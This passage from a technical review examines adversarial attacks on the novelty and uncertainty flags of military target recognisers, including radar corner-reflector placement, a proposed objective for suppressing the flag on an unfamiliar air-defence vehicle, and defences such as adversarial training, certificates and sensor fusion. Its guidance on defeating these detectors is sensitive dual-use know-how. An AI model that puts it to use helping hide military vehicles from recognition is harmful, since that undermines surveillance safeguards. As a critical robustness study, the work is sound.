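| One | 47.7% | 41.7% | 37.8% |
| Two | 15.5% | 22.2% | 15.6% |
| Three | 8.0% | 17.1% | 12.8% |

For each number of reflectors, Ye and colleagues mixed 500 clean images with 500 attacked ones. The AUROC was close to 0.9 in all nine combinations of network and attack. The alarm detected between 66% and 86% of the attacked images at a false alarm rate of 10%, and between 81% and 92% at a rate of 20%.

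They set the threshold using images from the same attack used in the test, but this probably made little difference. Their rule was to catch as many attacks as possible without exceeding a chosen false alarm rate. The lowest threshold that stays within that rate always does this, and the clean images largely determine where that threshold lies.

The false alarms are a bigger problem. Half of the test images were attacked. If instead only 10 of every 1,000 vehicles carried reflectors, analysts would receive 9 genuine alarms and 198 false ones, assuming 90% detection and a 20% false alarm rate.

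When the alarm goes off, the system also marks the pixels that most influenced the prediction. Marking 50 of the 7,744 pixels covered between 55% and 91% of the added reflectors, which would help an analyst decide whether the alarm is genuine. An attack that suppresses the alarm would also prevent the system from marking these pixels.

### No attack aimed at the score

OTSA was the only attack in these tests. It adjusts the reflectors to maximise

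L(F(X + I), y) + (λ/N) · [S_1 + … + S_N]

X is the original image, I is the simulated image of the N reflectors, and L is the classifier's loss for the true type y. Each S is highest when its reflector is on the vehicle, and λ sets the weight of that condition. The formula has no term for uncertainty, so OTSA is a label attack.

The attack's stopping rule may even have made the alarm more likely to go off. In the 2023 paper, the search stops once all the reflectors are on the vehicle and the network's confidence in the true type is low, for example below 10%, even if the network isn't confident in any one wrong type. Suppose every sampled network gives the true type 9%, half give the tank 81% and the howitzer 10%, and the other half swap those last two figures. The label is wrong, but the mutual information is about 0.32 nats, which could easily set off the alarm. If the attacker kept going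 until every sampled network gave the tank 97%, the mutual information would be close to zero.

An adaptive adversary would aim for that second result, most simply by maximising the sampled networks' average log-probability for one wrong type. Carlini and Wagner defeated Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector in much the same way. Ye and colleagues expect attacked images to have high uncertainty because attacks push them into regions where the network knows little. Attacks aimed only at changing the label did end up in those regions, but an attacker who can compute the uncertainty score can search for reflectors that move the image elsewhere.

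They also credit the idea to Smith and Gal, whose result no longer held after Feng and colleagues' corrections. This removes one reason to expect the effect to be general, though it doesn't undermine the radar measurements, which come from different networks and attacks.

A suppression attack could also fail. Attacks on photographs work by combining thousands of tiny changes. In OTSA's model, each reflector has seven properties, such as strength, position and length, so three reflectors give the attacker 21 numbers to adjust instead of 7,744. There may be no setting of those 21 numbers that makes all the sampled networks confident.

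The networks had also learned every vehicle type in the test. The alarm had to separate attacked images of familiar vehicles from clean ones, so the test doesn't show whether it would flag an unfamiliar air-defence vehicle, with or without reflectors.

### What newer work has attacked

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning* (Arun, Soni and Raj, 2026) reviews studies published from 2016 to 2025. Its table of standard attacks contains no attack on a novelty score. It lists three label attacks and ODIN, which is actually a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

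The review covers recognisers that reject unknown objects, and reports that one of them, OpenHybrid, had an AUROC of 0.91 for rejecting images of ships and an accuracy of 78.0% under a PGD attack. These seem to be separate tests, one with unfamiliar images and the other with attacked images of familiar vehicles, so neither shows what happens when someone attacks an unfamiliar image. Arun and colleagues also don't trace most of their figures to particular studies, so the numbers deserve little weight.

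Other recent papers still focus on labels. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) slightly warps the image instead of adding noise. In *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, Su, Quan and Cai (2025) try to mislead the network while keeping the altered image faithful to the original.

Lemeire and colleagues' SAIPAS is the most useful for planning a field test, because it doesn't require the attacker to know the direction from which the radar will look. A corner reflector gives a strong return over about a quarter of a circle, so four of them can cover every direction. The software searches for positions and angles that work on average over many views. In simulation, four reflectors with 30-centimetre plates fooled AConvNet 69.1% of the time, compared with 40.7% for three reflectors and 82.2% for eight. Four reflectors in random positions, still facing four different ways, fooled it only 7.4%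 of the time, so the attack's success depended on placement and not just on adding bright spots.

Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack with a real radar in flight.

*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) lists several earlier recognisers that reject unknown radar targets, some of them tested on MSTAR. But there appears to be no published attack designed to make such a recogniser, or any other OOD detector for radar targets, accept an unknown vehicle as a known one.

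*Adversarial Threats to Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition in Wireless Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of attack on software that identifies how a radio transmitter encodes its signal. The software could identify eight types of encoding and had to reject three others. The attack altered the unknown signals to raise the probability of the most likely known type, much as the Stabilizing Attack does with images. The table shows the share of unknown signals that each method recognised as unknown.

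| Method | No attack | Attack built for that method | Attack built for OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 23.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| CenterLoss | 25.7% | 0.0% | 15.8% |
| CGDL | 33.3% | 13.7% | 65.3% |
| OpenGAN | 33.7% | 8.6% | 37.5% |

The methods were poor even before the attack, so it could not make them much worse. The last column matters more for a vehicle crew, who would rarely have a copy of the enemy's recogniser. An attack built for OpenMax made CGDL reject about twice as many unknown signals as before. If radar recognisers behave the same way, reflectors designed with the wrong substitute model could expose the vehicle.

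Yang and colleagues used simulated signals and could change every value in them, so their results don't show whether a few reflectors would be enough.

### A direct test on radar

MSTAR already has much of the data a direct test needs. Its ten target types include the ZSU-23-4 air-defence vehicle, troop carriers, tanks and a howitzer. Engineers could train a recogniser on the other nine types and use the ZSU-23-4 as the unfamiliar one, then repeat the test with a different type held out each time. The BTR-60 troop carrier would probably be harder to flag as unfamiliar than the ZSU-23-4, because the similar BTR-70 would still be in the training set.

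MSTAR has images of the ZSU-23-4 from steep angles that it lacks for most other types, so the recogniser might flag those images because of the angle rather than the vehicle. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) trains on images taken 17 degrees below the horizontal, and its standard test uses images taken at 15 degrees. MSTAR covers all ten types at both angles, including 274 images of the ZSU-23-4 at 15 degrees.

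The background is harder to deal with. All of MSTAR's images of a given type show the same physical scene, and *SRAW-Attack* found a network that relied more on the background than on the vehicle. Such a network might flag the ZSU-23-4 because of the field it is parked in, which reflectors on the vehicle can't change. Engineers would have to mask the background or put all the vehicles on the same background.

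The reflectors should stay on the vehicle and come in sizes that a crew could carry. Their strength needs measuring, because MSTAR's brightness scale is arbitrary. Lemeire and colleagues had to assume that one reflector's peak was half as bright as the vehicles' average peak. The simulation should also combine echoes as waves, because two equal echoes in one pixel can produce an amplitude anywhere from zero to twice that of either echo. OTSA's formula adds brightness values instead.

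The objective would then be

minimise over Θ: [u(X_1 + I_1(Θ)) + … + u(X_N + I_N(Θ))] / N

where Θ holds the reflectors' positions and angles, X_n is the unfamiliar vehicle from direction n, I_n is the reflectors' contribution from the same direction, and u is the novelty score. The sum X_n + I_n stands for the combined image, with the echoes added as waves. For a Bayesian network, the attacker could instead maximise the average log-probability of the leading type. SAIPAS used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient, and with four reflectors it had only 13 numbers to choose. The same search would work even where a score has no usable gradient, as may have happened with EvNet.

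Testers should set the threshold on clean images of familiar vehicles, then test an unfamiliar vehicle with no reflectors, with randomly placed reflectors and with optimised ones. Suppose the system flags 80% of the images with no reflectors, 75% with random ones and 30% with optimised ones. Optimisation would account for 45 of the 50 percentage points lost. If random reflectors cut the figure to 35%, a crew could suppress the flag without knowing anything about the network.

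The testers would also have to report how accurately the recogniser names familiar vehicles. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) used simulated and measured radar images to show that OOD detection can't replace measuring a model's performance.

A further version should deny the attacker any access to the recogniser. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* considers an attacker who knows nothing about the target network or its training data, can't see its outputs and has only synthetic radar images. A real crew would be in a position close to this unless their side had captured a recogniser. If the optimised reflectors still suppressed the flag under those conditions, it would be worth testing them on a real vehicle with an airborne radar.

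## Defences and what they guarantee

Engineers can defend a novelty flag by training the network on attacked pictures, by proving a limit on how far an attack can move the novelty score, or by checking the vehicle with a second sensor. Only the proofs give guarantees, and they cover changes to the picture far smaller than those a coat of paint would make. Nearly all the measurements below come from public collections of digits, clothing and ordinary photographs, and the vehicle examples are invented.

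### Adversarial training

The most common defence attacks the training pictures and teaches the network to label them correctly anyway. It looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where L is the loss for the true label y. PGD usually does the inner search, so every training step needs extra passes through the network.

This training protects the label, but Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that it also protects the uncertainty score. Their proof covers two classes. Suppose that a picture shows class A with true probability z. With unlimited data, ordinary training brings the network's probability α to z. If attacks during training can shift that probability by up to β, the best value becomes

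α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, α is 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. The network starts out less confident, so an attacker must reduce the entropy by more to reach a given low value.

This argument is weak for a novelty flag because engineers set the threshold using familiar vehicles, whose scores also rise. If every score rises by 0.25 nats, so does the threshold, and the attacker's task is unchanged. The proof also assumes enough data to eliminate epistemic uncertainty, but the air-defence vehicle is a case where data is scarce and epistemic uncertainty is high.

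Ledda and colleagues took 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection, and attacked them with 150 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could reach for each image. The average gap was between 0.34 and 0.92 nats, out of a possible 2.30, for every network except one whose gradients they considered unreliable. The network with the smallest of these gaps had confidence about 39 points below its accuracy even without an attack. Its small gap is therefore not clearly a success, since the network was hard to make confident partly because its confidence was low in general.

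They also tested six of the networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images mixed with 800 images from CIFAR-100 classes the networks had never seen. The attack lowered uncertainty, according to the text and results, although one table caption has the opposite. For five networks, AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. These five did much better than the undefended ensemble in the group's 2023 study, which failed completely at the same budget. The sixth network fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

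Even the better results would disappoint an operator. Another measure in the study, read in the usual way, implies that networks set to accept 95% of familiar images flagged 30% to 49% of unfamiliar ones before the attack. After the attack, five networks flagged 22% to 31%, and the sixth flagged none.

The sixth network kept 64% accuracy under label attacks, only slightly below the 66% to 71% of the other five. An engineer who chose a network by its robust accuracy would have had little warning that its flag would fail.

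### A result that seems to disagree

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* that an attack on entropy harmed an adversarially trained network more than an undefended one. They trained Bayesian networks on handwritten digits and limited attacks to an L2 budget of 2. The table shows accuracy.

| Training | No attack | 50-step label attack | Attack that raises entropy |
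|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 6% | 89% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 79% |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 67% | 93% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 94% |

There is little real conflict with Ledda and colleagues. This attack raised entropy, which is the opposite of what a suppression attack does. It reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 8 points and the ordinary network's by 7, so most of the difference between them existed before the attack.

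The standard training in this test was also very weak. It used one-step attacks for half of each batch, and the resulting network kept only 14% accuracy against a 50-step attack. Adding random noise to the same kind of training attack raised accuracy to 67%. The first network may have learned to resist only the particular one-step attack it was trained on.

In another experiment, Arce and colleagues tested suppression directly. They mixed digits with pictures of clothing, attacked the clothing to lower its entropy and the digits to raise theirs, and kept the half with the lowest entropy. At every attack strength, the most accurate networks were the one trained on a mixture of attacks and one trained against a second network that learned to generate perturbations. These results, which the paper gives only as a chart, suggest that varied training attacks can help a novelty flag, at least on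 digits. Training on the mixture roughly doubled the time per batch, from 2.5 to 4.7 milliseconds, but added no computation to each prediction.

The same paper describes a defence that leaves training alone and tries to undo the attack afterwards. It asks which clean training picture could have become the picture received, then averages the network's predictions for the candidates. The weight of training picture x_i is

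w_i = p(x′ | x_i) / [p(x′ | x_1) + … + p(x′ | x_N)]

where p(x′ | x_i) is the probability that an attack would turn x_i into the received picture x′.

This looks dangerous for novelty detection, because the weights always sum to one. Suppose the air-defence vehicle has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ of being an attacked troop carrier and 10⁻⁵⁰ of being an attacked howitzer. Both explanations are extremely unlikely, but the troop carrier gets almost all the weight, so the system may report it confidently. Softmax has the same problem. The defence was also slow, taking 2.5 seconds per digit instead of 1.6 milliseconds.

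### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six existing kinds of adversarial training and found that better accuracy under attack did not reliably come with a better ranking of right and wrong answers. It then proposed EV-AT, a method meant to stop attacks from changing the evidence in evidential networks.

EV-AT works with the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, η = ln α. During training, PGD looks for the perturbation that changes η the most, and the network minimises

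evidential loss on the clean picture + β · D(η, η′)

where η′ comes from the attacked picture and D measures the difference. The logarithm is useful because it controls probabilities and total evidence together. If no entry of η moves by more than ρ, the total S changes by a factor of at most e^ρ and each probability by at most e^(2ρ).

In the earlier four-type example, the air-defence vehicle had S = 6 and a vacuity of 0.67. If an attack could move η by no more than 0.5, S could rise only to 9.9 and vacuity could fall only to 0.40, so the vehicle would still be flagged at a threshold of 0.3. But that limit isn't guaranteed for this vehicle, because training penalises changes only around familiar pictures.

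Sournac and colleagues measured undetected errors with a curve that plots the share of all images that are both accepted and wrong against the share accepted. A smaller area under the curve is better. Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images and four ways of varying the training images, the area was 6.52 on a scale of 100 for EV-AT, compared with 7.68 for the earlier method that had the best balance. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.8%. The attack was AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

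The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. It is smallest when every wrong answer ranks below every right one, and it then equals half the square of the error rate. The last column of the table gives this minimum. The figures are for the simplest way of varying the training pictures.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Area, attacked | Minimum area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3 | 11.7 |
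| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7 | 10.0 |

EV-AT and plain adversarial training are about equally close to their minimum areas, so EV-AT's area is smaller because it makes fewer mistakes. IKL-AT, one of the strongest earlier methods, makes slightly fewer mistakes under attack than EV-AT but ranks them worse.

Attacking the evidence during training made little difference. When Sournac and colleagues used an ordinary label attack instead, the average area in one setting was 6.38, slightly better than the 6.67 from attacking the evidence. The training term that keeps the evidence stable mattered far more, and removing it cut average accuracy from 71.5% to 20.1%. They report that their method needs no more computation than other adversarial training.

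These tests used label attacks on familiar classes, so they are relevant to the tank disguised as a fuel truck. They do not show whether EV-AT would flag an attacked air-defence vehicle.

### Training the network to doubt

A more direct method shows the network unfamiliar pictures, called outliers, and teaches it to be unsure about them. To resist suppression attacks, the training also perturbs each outlier to make the network as confident as possible:

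minimise over θ: average of L(f(x), y) over familiar pictures + λ · average over outliers o of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of c(o + δ) ]

Here c is the network's confidence, such as its highest probability, and λ weights the second term. Training lowers confidence at the point near each outlier where an attacker can raise it most, instead of only at the outlier.

The weakness of training on outliers is that engineers have to choose them. They can collect civilian cars, trees and older military vehicles, but the enemy may send something that resembles none of these. Kopetzki and colleagues similarly note that when data has no limits on its values, no one can describe everything that might count as unfamiliar. This weakness may explain PriorNet's poor results on house numbers after training with CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers. For the air-defence vehicle, the most useful outliers are probably other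 military vehicles with similar hulls, because the network learns little about the details that separate one vehicle from another when the outlier is as easy as a tree.

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, avoid this choice by using no outliers at all. They perturb familiar images to lower an ensemble's mutual information, then train the ensemble to give a higher value the larger the perturbation. The added loss is

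5 · ( [I(x′) − I(x)] / ln K − ε / ε_max )²

where I is mutual information, K is the number of classes, ε is the size of the perturbation and ε_max is 0.02, or about five brightness steps.

With ten classes, the loss trains the model to raise its entropy by 1.15 nats at half the maximum perturbation and by 2.30 nats, the highest possible value, at the full perturbation. The model learns to treat a familiar image as completely unfamiliar after certain faint changes, whereas ordinary adversarial training teaches it to ignore faint changes. This may help to catch attacks, but engineers would need to check whether dust or compression in ordinary pictures also triggers the flag.

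Everett and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a 1% false-alarm rate, because users of real systems rarely tolerate more. They rescaled this area so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect flag scores 1. A score of 0.75 means that the flag catches about half of the unfamiliar images, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 1%, and a score of 0.53 means that it catches about 6% of them.

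The table compares three ensembles of five networks with dropout. One was trained normally, one was trained on label attacks, and one used the new method. Adaptiope is a collection of product pictures.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Ordinary, clean | New, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Label-trained, attacked | New, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits / clothing | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
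| Clothing / digits | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet subset / Adaptiope | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The gains are large on small images but almost disappear on full-sized photographs, which are closer to what a drone's camera produces. The last row is well below the minimum of 0.75 claimed in the paper's abstract.

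Training on label attacks did not improve the uncertainty flag in this test, which is evidence against the idea that protecting labels is enough to protect the flag. But the test is stricter than Ledda and colleagues' AUROC because it allows very few false alarms, and the training used only one-step attacks.

The results on the house-number images show that the attack was poor. The new ensemble flagged these images better after the attack (0.84) than before it (0.68). Everett and colleagues used a single-step attack, the kind the ensemble had trained on, and left stronger attacks for later work. Zeng and colleagues' hardened ensembles were probably also tested against the kind of attack they had trained on.

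The method cut accuracy by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on the ImageNet subset. Training time on the ImageNet subset rose from 14 to 39 hours of graphics-card time, partly because mutual information depends on all five networks and they have to train together.

### Certificates

An experiment can show only that one attack failed, whereas a certificate also covers attacks within the budget that no one has invented yet.

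One way to get a certificate is to follow a range of values through the network instead of a single picture. Suppose that a unit computes 2a − b from two pixels, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and the attacker can move each by 0.1. The output is 0.7 without an attack and must stay between 0.4 and 1.0 with one. For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, a range with centre μ and half-width r becomes a range with

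centre Wμ + b and half-width |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. At the last layer, the ranges for the raw scores give an upper limit on the probability of every type. If that limit is too low for the system to accept the picture, no perturbation within the budget can silence the flag.

Interval bound propagation gives limits that are safe but often far too wide. Suppose two units both copy the same pixel, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always zero. But if the pixel can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, the calculation allows any answer from −0.2 to 0.2, because it treats the two units as independent. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so engineers normally have to train a network specially to keep its ranges narrow, which restricts what it can learn. Kopetzki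 and colleagues describe how Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) use the method to limit softmax confidence around unfamiliar pictures.

Published certificates start from a clean picture, but an operator sees only the picture that arrives, which may have been altered. To allow for this, the system can accept a picture only if it can certify that every picture within the budget would also have a low uncertainty score. If an attacker starts from a picture that the system would have flagged and stays within the budget, the original is among the pictures covered by the check, so the certificate fails and the system flags the altered picture. This rule causes more false alarms, because familiar vehicles close to the threshold will also fail the check.

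Another approach changes how the network computes confidence. Meinke and Hein, whose work Kopetzki and colleagues also cite, combine the network with two estimates of density. One, d_in(x), says how common pictures like x are in the training data, and the other, d_out(x), does the same for a broad set of outliers. With equal weights, the probability of type k is

p(k) = [ d_in(x) · p_net(k) + d_out(x) / K ] / [ d_in(x) + d_out(x) ]

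Far from the training data, d_in shrinks much faster than d_out, and every probability approaches 1/K. With five types and d_out 99 times as large as d_in, no probability can exceed 0.21, whatever the network outputs. This removes the confident regions that Hein and colleagues proved exist far from the data. The density depends on distance from fixed centres, and an attacker who can change a picture only slightly can reduce that distance only slightly, so confidence is also limited for every altered version of the picture that the attacker can make.

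But this guarantee is strongest for random noise and other inputs very unlike the training data. A picture of the air-defence vehicle, which shares the troop carrier's hull, could easily lie where d_in is high. The decision then depends on the network.

Meinke and colleagues (2021) combine the two ideas. A small separate network estimates the probability g(x) that the picture is familiar, and interval bounds limit how far an attack can raise g. The final output is

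p(k) = g(x) · p_net(k) + [1 − g(x)] / K

With five types and a certified upper limit of 0.2 on g, no type can get a probability above 0.36, even if the attacker completely controls the main classifier. The main classifier needs no special training, so it can keep its accuracy. The guarantee depends on the small network that produces g. That network has to learn from outliers, and it may give the air-defence vehicle a high g even without an attack.

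Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs each copy through the recogniser and takes the majority answer. To certify a flag, the answer is simply "flag" or "accept". If a share p of the copies raises the flag, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the majority answer can't change for any perturbation with an L2 norm below

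σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. In practice, p has to be a cautious estimate from a finite sample. Smoothing needs many passes for each picture, which gives up the speed of an evidential network, and the recogniser has to work on noisy pictures.

Kopetzki and colleagues used smoothing to produce what they describe as the first certificates for evidential and related networks. They also trained these networks on label attacks, uncertainty attacks and random noise. The networks could become robust on familiar inputs or unfamiliar ones, but not both.

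Part of the difficulty is geometric. Suppose a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one are a distance d apart. A system might be guaranteed to accept everything within some radius of the familiar picture and to flag everything within some radius of the unfamiliar one. The two radii can't both be larger than d/2, however good the network is, because the system would then have to both accept and flag the picture halfway between the two pictures.

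### Certified radii and a coat of paint

Repainting a vehicle changes the image by far more than these radii. If the vehicle fills half of a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale picture and new paint changes each of its pixels by 0.3, the L2 size of the change is 0.3 × √5,000, or about 21, which is 37 times the certified radius of 0.58. Even the small panel from the earlier example, which fills 2% of the picture and changes each pixel there by 0.26, produces a change of size 3.7. In the L-infinity norm, the new paint's change is 0.3, nearly ten times a budget of 8/255.

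Adding more noise can't close the gap, because certifying a radius of 21 with 99% agreement would require noise with a standard deviation of about 9. The full range from black to white is only 1, so that much noise would hide the vehicle completely.

The certified radius is also limited by the distance between the pictures. If the air-defence vehicle differs from the troop carrier only in its upper structure, say by 0.3 in each of 1,000 pixels, the two pictures are 9.5 apart, and no system can certify both at a radius above 4.7. A radius of 21 around the picture of the air-defence vehicle would include the picture of the real troop carrier, which the system ought to accept.

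These certificates therefore protect against someone who has broken into the camera feed and makes changes too faint to notice. A useful certificate for paint would have to be based on practical limits, such as which surfaces the crew can reach and what colours are available, rather than on the size of the change alone.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. Cresswell (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that it returns a set of possible labels instead of one, and that a larger set means more uncertainty. Engineers choose an error rate and set aside labelled examples for calibration. They score each example by how poorly the network's output matches the true label, for example by subtracting the probability the network gave that label from one.

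With 99 calibration vehicles and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. For a new vehicle, the system returns every type whose score is at or below that threshold. The score for the new vehicle's true type is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 90, and the true type is in the returned set, at least 90% of the time.

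The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new vehicle with any calibration vehicle would not change the probabilities. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing an image for the score it will get. If PGD pushes the true type's score above the threshold every time, the true type is never in the set, and coverage falls from the guaranteed 90% to zero.

The guarantee fails for an unlisted vehicle even without an attack, because the vehicle's true type can't be in a set drawn from the list. Engineers can apply the same ranking argument to a novelty flag by setting its threshold at a high percentile of familiar vehicles' uncertainty scores. This guarantees a limit on false alarms, say 5%, but not that the flag will catch any given share of unfamiliar vehicles. The limit on false alarms would still hold even if an attack suppressed every correct flag.

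Sournac and colleagues note that attacks can make conformal methods unreliable and that researchers have developed robust versions. The basic repair is to raise the threshold by the most that an attack could add to the true type's score. If a certificate shows that no attack within the budget can add more than 0.2, engineers can raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. The set then contains the true type at least 90% of the time despite the attack, as long as the attacker stays within the budget and the vehicles, before any attack, resemble those used for calibration.

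Raising the threshold by the possible change would help with the tank disguised as a fuel truck, because "tank" would stay in the set. But it would make the air-defence vehicle harder to catch, because a higher threshold lets more types into the set, and a system that raises the flag when the set is empty would raise it less often. To protect that flag, engineers would have to lower the threshold by the same amount, and familiar vehicles would then cause more false alarms. The larger sets from a higher threshold are also less useful to an analyst, who may learn only that the vehicle is a tank, a howitzer or a fuel truck.

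### Other sensors and repeated looks

A second sensor can help if the change that fools the first doesn't also fool the second. Suppose that an attack suppresses a camera's flag 30% of the time and a thermal sensor's flag 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, both flags stay silent in 9% of cases. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195

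or about 20%. If they always happen together, it is 30%, and the second sensor adds nothing.

Testing two recognisers on ordinary vehicles can't establish that they fail independently. They may make unrelated mistakes on an undisguised howitzer and still fail together when a crew uses a disguise designed to fool both, such as a multi-spectral cover. They may also share training labels, a supplier or part of the network, in which case someone who steals one model learns a good deal about the other.

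No one seems to have published a test of a suppression attack against a novelty flag that combines a camera with a thermal or radar sensor. The closest measured evidence comes from van Lier and colleagues' detector tests, in which patterns built for one kind of video lost more than half of their effect on another. However, the attacker had not tried to fool both at once, and the tests measured missed detections.

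Repeated looks with the same sensor are cheaper but less independent. In Lemeire and colleagues' radar simulation, four reflectors fooled the network 69% of the time, averaged over different directions. If three looks were independent, all three would be fooled 33% of the time. But the reflectors might work from almost every direction on one side of the vehicle and fail on the other. Three looks from the side where they work would then be little better than one. A drone that circles the vehicle should therefore gain more from repeated looks than one that hovers.

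The drawback is again false alarms. If each of two sensors flags 5% of familiar vehicles, and either flag is enough to call an analyst, up to 10% of familiar vehicles will need a check. With ten independent looks, about 40% will. Requiring two or three flags lowers the rate, but then a crew can avoid a check without suppressing every flag.

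## Whether any flag survives an adaptive adversary

An adaptive adversary designs the attack around the defence. Researchers who tested detectors this way usually defeated them, including detectors that had caught nearly every attack in their designers' own tests. Most of this evidence concerns detectors built to spot attacked pictures of familiar objects, rather than detectors built to spot unfamiliar objects. The tests used digits, public photographs and, in one case, chemical measurements of wine. None used military imagery, and the vehicle examples are invented.

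### Ten detectors and three attackers

The dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017 was one of ten they studied from seven papers. They tried three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's weights. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector works and how its designers trained it, but has only a substitute detector trained on other data.

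Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had claimed even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger label attack. One detector used the outputs of the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network and caught 99% of the pictures altered by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean pictures.

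Another design added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a network that reads digits. It caught 98.5% of the digits altered by the stronger attack when the attacker ignored the extra class. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. By their count, five of the ten detectors made the attacker's job no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

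A quirk in the test images can make a detector look more robust than it is. One detector told clean digits from attacked ones by a statistical difference in the image border, which is almost always black in that dataset. Ordinary attacks left faint marks there, but an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. A detector trained to spot digital attacks on vehicle images might likewise learn to look for speckle in the sky, which painting the vehicle would not produce.

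The most relevant result for distance-aware networks comes from a detector that measured how close a picture's features were to those of training pictures with the same label. On CIFAR-10, the detector rated the attacked version of a picture as more typical than the original 80% of the time, although the attack was not designed to cause this.

### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

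Researchers responded by attacking their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, although almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks. Most were no more robust than an undefended network. One of the thirteen was ADP, which trains ensemble members to disagree.

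The tools for a better attack already existed, so the earlier tests had failed because of how people ran them. Some designers had reused an attack built for a different defence, and others had optimised a quantity that measured success poorly. This second mistake would be easy to make with a novelty flag that checks both vacuity and the highest probability. A tester who minimises only vacuity may produce pictures that the probability check still flags, and wrongly conclude that the recogniser resists attack.

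A defence can also seem strong because it blocks the gradient. If the recogniser first rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually changes nothing, and PGD has no direction to follow. Attackers usually get around this by running the picture through the real rounding step but computing the gradient as if that step returned its input unchanged. Against detectors, Tramèr and colleagues found that copying the inner features of a natural picture from another class often worked, much as Liang and colleagues did with their chest X-ray.

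*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences it examined. Passing a standard package of attacks is therefore only a first check on a defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken, and judges that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

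### Newer detectors

The multi-step attacks on uncertainty by Ledda, Feng, Kopetzki and their colleagues were adaptive in the basic sense that they optimised a measure of the model's uncertainty. Recent work on detecting attacked pictures shows how much adaptation matters.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector based on the idea that an attack disturbs a few layers of a network far more than the rest. Small added networks reconstruct the earlier layers' outputs from the last layer's, and large errors suggest an attack. The detector also measures how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly transformed. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 99.99 out of 100 against AutoAttack and 99.85 against a one-step attack.

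They then attacked the detector itself. The table gives the share of pictures for which the attacker failed to change the label and evade the detector at the same time, counting only pictures that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. The detector's threshold allowed 5% false alarms.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Budget | Attacker failed |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal-PGD, which knows the detector | 0.01 | 75.4% |
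| Orthogonal-PGD | 8/255 | 33.7% |
| PGD on the label and the detector's full score | 8/255 | 20.7–23.4% |
| The same, against an adversarially trained network | 8/255 | 93.3–93.6% |
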